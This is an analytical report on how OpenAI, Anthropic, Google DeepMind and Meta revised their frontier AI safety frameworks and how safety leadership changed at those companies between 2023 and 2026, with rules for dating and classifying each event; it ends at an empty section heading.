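# Safety leadership changes and safety framework revisions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, 2023–2026

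## What are safety frameworks, and who in a company looks after them?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. These policies deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that people can no longer control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build some of the most capable models (known as "frontier" models), each published a framework between 2023 and 2025 and have since revised it. Over the same years, many of the people responsible for safety at these companies left or took other jobs, and the companies reorganized their safety teams.

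METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. These commitments were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets similar duties for the companies that sign it.

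The table lists the four frameworks in the order they appeared. Anthropic's date is the day version 1.0 took effect, as listed in Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's date comes from the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. The risk areas are those METR listed in December 2025, and some have changed since.

| Company | Safety framework | First published | Risk areas, December 2025 |
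|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 19 September 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
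| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |

### What a framework contains

A developer first has to choose its risk areas. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks a capability only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a risk fails any of these five tests, OpenAI can move it to a list for further research or remove it from the framework, as it did with persuasion in 2025. A company can therefore change its duties a good deal without changing the rules for the risks it keeps.

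Within each area, the company then describes one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger duties. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then keep the model under security controls that meet its High standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company.

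The level above High is "Critical". In biology, a model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it could carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", by identifying the main paths to severe harm and the minimum ability a model would need to cause harm that way. Meta considers how far a model would *uniquely* enable a particular threat scenario, which depends partly on what an attacker could already do by other means.

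Evaluations are tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides in advance which scores count as warning signs. It can follow these tests with what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. They also give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

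The scores alone do not settle the question, so it matters more who interprets them. OpenAI's framework provides for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

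Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict access to trusted users, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). For a model that its developer cannot fully trust, OpenAI's framework adds safeguards such as human approval of the model's actions and limits on its internet access.

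In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The four companies here were in both groups. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model the company had placed at its Critical level, for cybersecurity, so OpenAI's rule for Critical models now applies to an actual model.

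The stopping rules also have exceptions. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Older versions of Anthropic's framework had a similar escape clause in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund, who think many readers took the pause commitment to be firmer than it was.

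Finally, all twelve frameworks provide for their own amendment. OpenAI, for example, promises to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. All the other promises in a framework depend on these provisions, because the company that made the promises can also rewrite them.

### Who drafts, who applies and who approves

At OpenAI, the Preparedness team does much of the drafting. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the team responsible for maintaining the framework and doing the technical work, including research, evaluations, forecasts and regular reports. The head of preparedness runs the team, while the head of safety systems has a broader job covering the safeguards in the company's models. Neither post has the power to block a release or a revision.

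The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, applies the framework. For each model, it reads a Capabilities Report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report to assess how much risk remains. The SAG can recommend deploying the model, gathering more evidence, or strengthening safeguards it finds insufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

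The same leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can also decide without the SAG, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand information, review a decision and, where necessary, have the board reverse it.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues for the harsh conclusion in its title. The framework's decision rules partly support that conclusion, because they leave so much to one person's discretion. The board's power to reverse decisions suggests that the rules impose some constraint, although the board has to choose to use it.

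The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own update procedure. OpenAI (2026) described it as an account of how the company meets the new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Those who may propose updates to the new document include the SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Neither document requires a board vote before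 a change takes effect.

Anthropic gives more responsibility to a single post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 2.2 of its policy, which METR excerpts, made the officer responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy was "designed and implemented effectively". The officer could order a full assessment of a model, received anonymous reports of violations from staff, and shared decisions on the company's capability and safeguard reports with the chief executive. The officer still oversees compliance under version 3.0, but someone else can write the policy. Williams and Freund name Holden Karnofsky as the person who led the development of version 3.0.

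Anthropic requires approval at a higher level. Under version 2 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust now also help apply the policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the risk others already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Version 3.2, of April 2026, lets the Trust request outside review of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

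Google DeepMind assigns oversight of its framework to committees. Version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2025, named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council among the bodies that could approve the response when a model triggered a warning. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company carries out the framework. Meta's 2025 framework is less specific about who is responsible. A leadership team may ask for more testing, require further mitigations or approve a release, and no single safety officer has a role like the one at Anthropic.

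The effect of a departure therefore differs between companies. When OpenAI's head of preparedness leaves, the company loses someone who maintains the rules and can propose new ones, but the person who approves them stays. At Anthropic, a new Responsible Scaling Officer would bring a different person into both the drafting and the decisions. At Google DeepMind, the council would continue to meet after a senior person left. Its balance of opinion might change, but outsiders could not easily see that.

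### Why people compare the two timelines

News of safety leadership changes and framework revisions often arrives close together. On 11 July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety with research as its head of safety left, the latest in "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments". In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). This was 38 days after the report of the merger, so it is natural to ask whether the two are related.

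One view is that safety leaders keep the rules from being weakened while they are in their jobs, because they write the drafts and can argue against weaker versions. Once they leave, nobody of the same standing makes that argument. At OpenAI, they would have to rely on persuasion because their posts carry little formal power. On this view, replacements matter too, since OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a year at a time and can therefore choose who reviews the next draft.

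Revisions could also cause departures, with people leaving because the company has weakened its promises, or because they have seen a draft and know that it is about to. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October 2026 is fairly close to this. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's major releases. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) describes the essay he then published in The Atlantic, whose title gives a broken culture as his reason for leaving, which is a broader complaint than an objection to any one revision.

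A third view is that safety framework changes and safety staff departures don't cause each other, but both result from pressures on the company. Competition is the most obvious pressure. Anthropic defended version 3.0 by arguing that a developer who slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones, and OpenAI added its provision for rivals in a 2025 revision that split safety experts, as Fortune (2025) reported. Another pressure is the growing capability of the models. OpenAI said it rewrote its framework in 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which it had mostly written in 2023. New laws can also force a company to publish new documents on a date it did not choose. The desire for growth is a further pressure. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta,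 alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, though this is one side's claim in a lawsuit. A company under such pressures might well loosen its rules and lose its safety staff in the same few months, even if nobody resigned over the rules and nobody who left had been defending them.

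## What counts as a change of safety leadership, and when did it happen?

Testing any of these explanations requires a dated list of safety leadership changes. Two people working from the same news should produce the same list, so they need a fixed rule for what to include, because journalists use "safety team" loosely and companies often move people without announcing it.

### Which changes go on the list

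A change goes on the list if it fits one of six types and passes a seniority test. The table gives an OpenAI example of each type. The 2024 examples are from Obsolete's newsletter article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025), and the 2026 examples are from TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

| Type | What happens | Example at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
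| Departure | A safety leader leaves the company | Jan Leike, co-lead of the Superalignment team, May 2024 |
| Reassignment | A safety leader stays but takes another job | Aleksander Mądry, from head of Preparedness to work on AI reasoning, July 2024 |
| Dissolution | The company ends a safety team and its members scatter | AGI Readiness, October 2024 |
| Merger | A safety team moves as a group into a larger team | Safety and research, July 2026 |
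| New reporting line | A safety team answers to a different executive | Safety teams to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, July 2026 |
| Appointment | Someone takes over a safety team or post, including a new one | Saachi Jain, interim head of safety systems, July 2026 |

In this report, a safety team is one whose main job is to study, test for, reduce or prepare for severe harm from the company's models. The evidence for this should be the company's description of the team when it was set up. Later descriptions deserve less weight because a company that has just closed a team has a reason to make it sound less important.

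To pass the seniority test, a person must have led a safety team or held a safety post named in the company's framework. The test includes framework posts because some influential people lead no team. For example, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the board committee that can halt an OpenAI release it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's documents also give roles to the chief executive and the general counsel, but these are not safety posts, so hiring a new general counsel is not a change of safety leadership.

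Some of these posts change hands without a public announcement. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for two months, which puts her appointment around mid-February. The post has a one-year term, so the list should also note when a change of chair was already due.

Changes that come from one decision count as one event, because counting them separately would treat one decision as several pieces of evidence. The July 2026 reorganization at OpenAI is therefore one event, although it included a departure, a merger, a new reporting line and an interim appointment, all in one memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

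The list doesn't record whether a change was good or bad for safety. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also spread out safety and responsibility staff. The companies argued that this work should happen throughout the organization instead of in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Either side could be right about a particular team, so calling an event a dissolution doesn't show whether it hurt safety.

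### What this leaves out

The biggest omission is individual researchers. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Most of those exits would fail the seniority test, so a company could lose many of the people who test its models and write its policies but have few leadership changes listed.

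It still makes sense to leave out individual exits, because companies don't publish lists of their safety staff. Outsiders mostly hear about the people who choose to speak publicly, so a list of exits would partly reflect who talks to reporters. Estimates like Kokotajlo's are useful background, but his is one former employee's account and doesn't date each exit.

The list also excludes general executive turnover. On 25 September 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer Mira Murati, its research chief Bob McGrew and another research leader, Barret Zoph, announced that they were leaving, according to *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024). None of them held a safety post, although executives at that level can greatly affect safety work. Business Insider counted twelve executive exits at OpenAI by mid-August 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI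 split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). These exits belong on a separate list because a wave of them may point to a company-wide problem that also affects the safety framework.

Policy jobs are harder to classify. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), a fellow at the think tank announced a move to OpenAI as head of Strategic Futures, a new team for shaping frontier AI policy within the company. The team could work on the safety framework, but its description doesn't make severe harm its main concern. The appointment is therefore treated as borderline and excluded from the main count.

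### Four dates for one event

A leadership change can have four dates: when someone decided on it, when the company told staff, when the public first heard about it, and when the person last worked in the job. These dates can be weeks apart, and outsiders rarely know all of them.

Johannes Heidecke's departure as OpenAI's head of safety systems is a typical case. The decision date is unknown. Chen told staff in a memo, and Wired reported it on Friday, 10 July 2026. TNW wrote the next day that Heidecke "is leaving", while Gizmodo's headline described him as having already left. By 17 August the Financial Times listed him among people who had recently left, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Even the date of the first public report is easy to get wrong by a day. OpenAI announced a framework rewrite on 18 August, which was 39 days after Wired's report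 but 38 days after TNW's.

Repeated coverage causes a similar problem. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported on the morning of 15 May that Leike was leaving within hours of his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever. Two days later, after Leike had explained his reasons, Fortune (2024) described his resignation as coming a couple of days after Sutskever's. A reader who relied only on the later article would misdate Leike's exit, and one who used both might count it twice.

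The choice of date can also reverse the order of two events. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since July 2024, left that role around late March 2025 to do hands-on work on healthcare, and announced the move on LinkedIn about three weeks later. Around noon the next day, shortly after Obsolete had asked the company for comment, OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Obsolete then published its report on his move. The leadership change therefore came before the new framework unless it is dated by Obsolete's report.

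| Date chosen for the change | Position relative to version 2 |
|---|---|
| Candela stops leading the team | About 22 days before |
| His LinkedIn post | 1 day before |
| Obsolete's report | Later the same day |

Candela left the job about three weeks before OpenAI published the framework, though a reader who dated the move by Obsolete's report might think he left after seeing the published version. The order of events doesn't settle why he left. He could still have been reacting to a draft, since OpenAI's spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version.

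The right date depends on the question. To find out whether losing a safety leader made it easier to weaken the framework, we need the date that person stopped taking part in the drafting. We need the date they decided to leave if the question is whether a draft led them to go. The date of the first public report doesn't suit either question very well, but it is available for almost every event on the list, so it is the practical choice when a single date is unavoidable.

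Dating leadership changes by when they were reported introduces a bias. A company publishes its own framework, so the publication date is easy to check, but a quiet reassignment may take weeks to reach the press. Some leadership changes will therefore appear to follow a revision that they preceded. The opposite can happen when a move is announced in advance. The new head of Strategic Futures announced the job on 18 June 2026 and was due to start on 6 July.

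An uncertain date is safer to record as an interval between the earliest and latest days the change could have happened. Suppose a leadership change happened between day *a* and day *b*, and the company published a revision on day *r*. The gap is then between *r* − *b* and *r* − *a* days. The leadership change came first if both numbers are positive, and the revision came first if both are negative. If one is positive and the other negative, the order is unknown, and nobody should use the middle of the interval to decide it.

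Candela changed jobs between 1 and about 22 days before he posted about it, but the exact day is unclear.

Time zones can also make a date uncertain by a day. Altman posted his note about the September 2024 departures shortly after 5 p.m. Pacific time on the 25th, according to Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff*, but the copy in Fortune (2024) is dated 26 September. Both dates refer to the same event, and it makes sense to use the local date at the company's headquarters.

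### Was Mission Alignment a safety team?

On the same day, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, would become OpenAI's head of Mission Alignment. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist".

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know the exact day the team closed. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam described his new job without mentioning the end of the old team. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) cited Platformer at 11:38 a.m. Indian time on 12 February, when it was still the evening of 11 February in San Francisco, so the team closed no later than that. "Recent weeks" gives no firm earliest date, but a generous reading of six weeks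 would put it at about the start of January.

OpenAI's next framework document, the Frontier Governance Framework, came out on 28 May 2026, between 106 and about 147 days after the team closed, so the uncertainty about the closing date doesn't affect the order of events.

Whether the closure belongs on the list at all is a harder question. OpenAI called the team "a support function" for helping employees and the public understand the mission and AI's impact, as Data Phoenix reported. A company might well say that about a team it had just closed. But Altman's description at the start was similar: Achiam would work across the company to get everything, including the culture, right for the mission. A biography on OpenAI's own forum, OpenAI (2026), has him "defining and evangelizing the mission". (The same page, from April 2026, still calls him head of Mission Alignment, so company biographies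 are poor evidence for dates.)

OpenAI also had other technical safety teams. *Hello World*, the introduction to its alignment research blog, names separate Alignment and Safety Systems teams. Kolter testified in court in 2026 that the company's safety groups included an alignment team that helps train models to follow human values, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He also discussed the end of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The summary of his testimony doesn't mention Mission Alignment, but this is weak evidence because he may not have been asked about it.

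There is also a case for counting Mission Alignment as a safety team. Achiam had been a safety researcher, and according to Data Phoenix, checking OpenAI's operations against its mission covered some aspects of safe development. TNW called the team Superalignment's successor, which is probably an exaggeration. Superalignment did research on controlling AI smarter than humans, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Mission Alignment had about seven people and a broad brief about the company's purpose. Its name referred to keeping the company true to its mission, whereas "alignment" in Superalignment meant getting AI systems to pursue the right goals.

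Under the rule, Mission Alignment is not a safety team, but it is a borderline case, so the table shows how many safety teams OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and August 2026 both with and without it. The count also depends on whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which the company denies, so the table shows both possibilities.

| | Mission Alignment excluded | Mission Alignment included |
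|---|---|---|
| Preparedness still exists | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI closed Preparedness | 3 | 4 |

All four totals include Superalignment and AGI Readiness. AGI Readiness is a fairly close call because its leader, Miles Brundage, came from policy research and worked on regulation and AI's effects on society, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. It counts because its subject was whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for far more powerful systems. Counting only technical teams would exclude AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, leaving a total of one, or two if OpenAI closed Preparedness.

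The rule excludes Achiam's later departure from OpenAI, even if Mission Alignment counts as a safety team, because he was by then chief futurist, studying how AI would change the world. He had left by August 2026, and news stories listed him alongside Heidecke.

### Lists in the press

News articles often end with a list of the safety teams a company has closed, but copying one is risky because two lists with the same total can include different teams. In July 2026, TNW listed three for OpenAI: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August, it again counted three, but with Preparedness in place of Mission Alignment. Data Phoenix had called Mission Alignment the second "mission-focused" team to close, leaving out AGI Readiness. The Decoder treated AGI Readiness and Superalignment as similar security teams, although they did different work.

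Dates often become more exact as other outlets repeat a story. Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved a team "in recent weeks". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) cites Platformer but says this happened "on Wednesday", which was the day the news came out, after the team had closed.

Corrections spread less well than the original claim. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents the closure of Preparedness as fact. TNW put OpenAI's denial at the top of its article but left the original text unchanged. TNW relied on a single Financial Times report, so repeating its account adds no independent evidence. For each event, the list should cite the earliest report and any later correction, and treat copies of that report as the same source.

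## What counts as a framework revision, and was it a tightening or a loosening?

Revisions are easier to date than departures, but a revision can still have three dates: the date printed on the document, the date the new rules take effect, and the date the company announces them. The printed date may be missing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, has no date or version number in its text, and the only date available is that of the web page announcing it, 28 May 2026.

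OpenAI has 30 days to publish material changes to that document, so a new rule could apply for a month before outsiders see it. Someone who resigned during that month would appear to have left before the revision, even though the company had already changed its rules.

Publication date is the best default for dating a revision, because outsiders can usually check it and leadership changes are also dated by their first public report. If the revision took effect on a different date, the report should give that date too. Neither date shows when the company settled on the text, which may have been months earlier. OpenAI's statement on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework doesn't count as a revision, because OpenAI was only promising one.

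### Five kinds of change

| Type | What the company does | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Issues a framework where it had none, as Meta did in February 2025 | Date it, but give it no direction, since there is no earlier text to compare |
| Major version | Replaces the text under a new main number, as OpenAI did in April 2025 | Count it as a revision |
| Minor version | Amends the text under a smaller number, as Anthropic did with version 3.2 | Count it if it changes a duty |
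| Unannounced edit | Alters the text without a notice or a new number | Count it if it changes a duty, and date it to the interval between two saved copies |
| Separate document | Publishes another policy that changes its practice and leaves the framework as it was | List it separately |

Companies choose their own version numbers, so they are a poor guide to how much changed. Anthropic's version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in who reviews its Risk Reports, though it was numbered like a small correction.

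Unannounced edits are the hardest to catch. ConductAtlas, which compares old and new copies of web pages, flagged two modified sentences on OpenAI's page announcing the Frontier Governance Framework, but only the material around the announcement had changed. The framework is a separate file, so comparing copies of the announcement page would not reveal edits to it. Because the file has no version number, an outsider would need a saved copy to notice an unannounced change.

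### Is the Frontier Governance Framework a revision?

OpenAI wrote this document to serve as both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) requires and the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. Outsiders therefore see only a summary of what OpenAI has promised under the EU code.

The document covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets three tiers of model ability for each risk except harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The loss-of-control tiers are also mostly exploratory. The document also covers security, safety incidents, outside experts and the reports that OpenAI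 must write about its models. OpenAI will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

OpenAI's legal department decides which updates to the document are necessary. The company must assess the whole framework at least once a year, taking account of new laws, more capable models, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The section titled "Update and approval process" gives the boards only oversight and doesn't name anyone who approves updates.

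There is a good case for calling this a revision, because it added promises that OpenAI had not made in the Preparedness Framework. Those promises may also cost more to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

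On the other side, the text of the Preparedness Framework did not change, including its thresholds, decision rules and provision for rivals. When OpenAI announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* later described the framework as "updated in 2025" and did not mention a 2026 update. A company's own description can be self-serving, but the new document fits this one because it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release.

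The Preparedness Framework required the same things of OpenAI on 29 May as it had on 27 May, so the Frontier Governance Framework is a separate document and is not in the main count of revisions. Because including it would add a revision 43 days before Wired reported OpenAI's July reorganization, any result that depends on the main count should be checked against a second count that includes it.

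Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues chose to score because it was more comprehensive. The same rule excludes the compliance document from Anthropic's main count.

### Judging direction clause by clause

The best way to judge whether a revision tightened or loosened a framework is to look for each clause of the old text in the new one, because a reader who starts from the new text will miss what the company deleted. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues found no firm commitment of that kind in any of the twelve frameworks they scored, including OpenAI's later version.

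For each clause, the question is whether the company now has to do more, less or the same in a given situation. The answers fall under six headings:

- **Duties** are the things a company must do when a model crosses a threshold.
- **Thresholds** loosen when a model has to be more dangerous before it triggers a duty, or when the wording becomes too vague to test.
- **Scope** is the range of risks and models that the framework covers.
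- **Discretion** is the room that managers have to decide otherwise. It can turn on one word. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but its August version has only "we may notify".
- **Outside checks** are tests and reviews by people who don't work for the company.
- **Transparency** is what the company must publish.

Suppose OpenAI had issued the Frontier Governance Framework as version 3 of the Preparedness Framework, replacing version 2. The table's thresholds row relies on METR's extracts, and its last two rows rely partly on how Stelling and colleagues read version 2.

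| Heading | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI must not deploy a model with unacceptable risk, but no tier automatically halts development | Looser |
| Thresholds (biology) | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Tier 2: the same wording | Unchanged |
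| Scope | Harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident; manipulation is added | Tighter |
| Discretion | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No provision for rivals, but OpenAI decides what risk is "acceptable" | Mixed |
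| Outside checks | Third parties validate security and stress-test safeguards | External assessors check security; OpenAI "may" consult experts on safeguards | Looser, if the old wording was a firm duty |
| Transparency | OpenAI publishes test results for major releases | It also publishes material changes to the framework, with reasons | Tighter |

This revision can reasonably be called a tightening or a loosening, depending on whether the reader cares more about which harms the framework covers or about requiring a company to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. Counting the tightened and loosened rows wouldn't settle the matter, because a public list of changes can't make up for losing a duty to halt development.

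A revision should count as a tightening or a loosening only if all its changes go in that direction. Otherwise it is mixed, and the record should give the direction under each heading. Any change to the rules on stopping development or deployment should have its own entry, because those promises are the most expensive for a company to keep.

The company's reasons for a revision belong in a separate column from whether it was a tightening or a loosening. Stelling and colleagues complain that some companies weakened commitments without explaining why, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. They contrast this with Anthropic's long public explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. That explanation helps readers decide whether the change was wise, but the change is still a loosening. A change in the text also doesn't prove a change in practice, since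 a company might shorten its public policy while keeping stricter rules internally.

Some duties can weaken while the text stays the same. Meta's threshold depends on whether its model would *uniquely* enable an attack, so the same model becomes less likely to cross it as rivals release similar ones. This doesn't count as a revision, but it means an old framework may be less demanding than when the company wrote it.

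### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

METR checks which of nine elements each framework includes, rather than scoring the frameworks. The elements include capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a procedure for updates. This check is useful for finding a missing element, but a company could weaken a clause considerably and still be counted as having it.

In a more detailed study from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores range from 0% to 100%, with "we may" scoring lower than "we will". The median company scored 18%. A company that took the best provision from any of the twelve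 on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. The scores measure what a company has written down, and a badly designed process can still score well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, based on the judgment of seven experts. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence for the panel up to 3 June 2026. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give a particular point. The table also shows safety framework grades from two earlier editions, the July *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its December 2025 successor.

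| Company | SaferAI study | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C− |

In its study, SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the study's scores are not its most recent.

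The two organizations disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written commitments, whereas other assessments also considered research and reports on individual models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks also concerns the published policies and uses SaferAI's indicators. The experts' freedom to weigh the evidence probably matters too. A lead of one percentage point is also too small to mean much, especially as the SaferAI study gives OpenAI's governance score as 35% in one place and 39% in another.

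Reviewers disagreed about version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which widened the framework's scope but made some of the company's promises less firm. The Future of Life Institute's grade rose from D+ to C+ in the edition after its release, and the institute later praised the company for covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Stelling and colleagues lowered several scores because the new version had vaguer thresholds, left more to the company's discretion and no longer named the councils involved in decisions.

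Changes in scores over time need similar care. Meta overtook Google DeepMind between SaferAI's October 2024 and July 2025 rounds. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the July round. SaferAI considered all public documents, including research papers, in the first round but only the frameworks in the second, so the change in method could partly explain Meta's gain on Google DeepMind.

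Anthropic's grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from C+ to B− after version 3.0 of its policy removed the promise to pause. One expert on the panel thought the removal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel also credited Anthropic for its detailed definitions and for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The panel had also gained a new member since the previous edition, so the policy may not account for all of the rise. The institute's written findings are more useful than its grades for judging whether a revision tightened or loosened a framework. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, including the two companies whose grades had gone up since December.

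## What was the order of events at OpenAI from November 2023 to September 2024?

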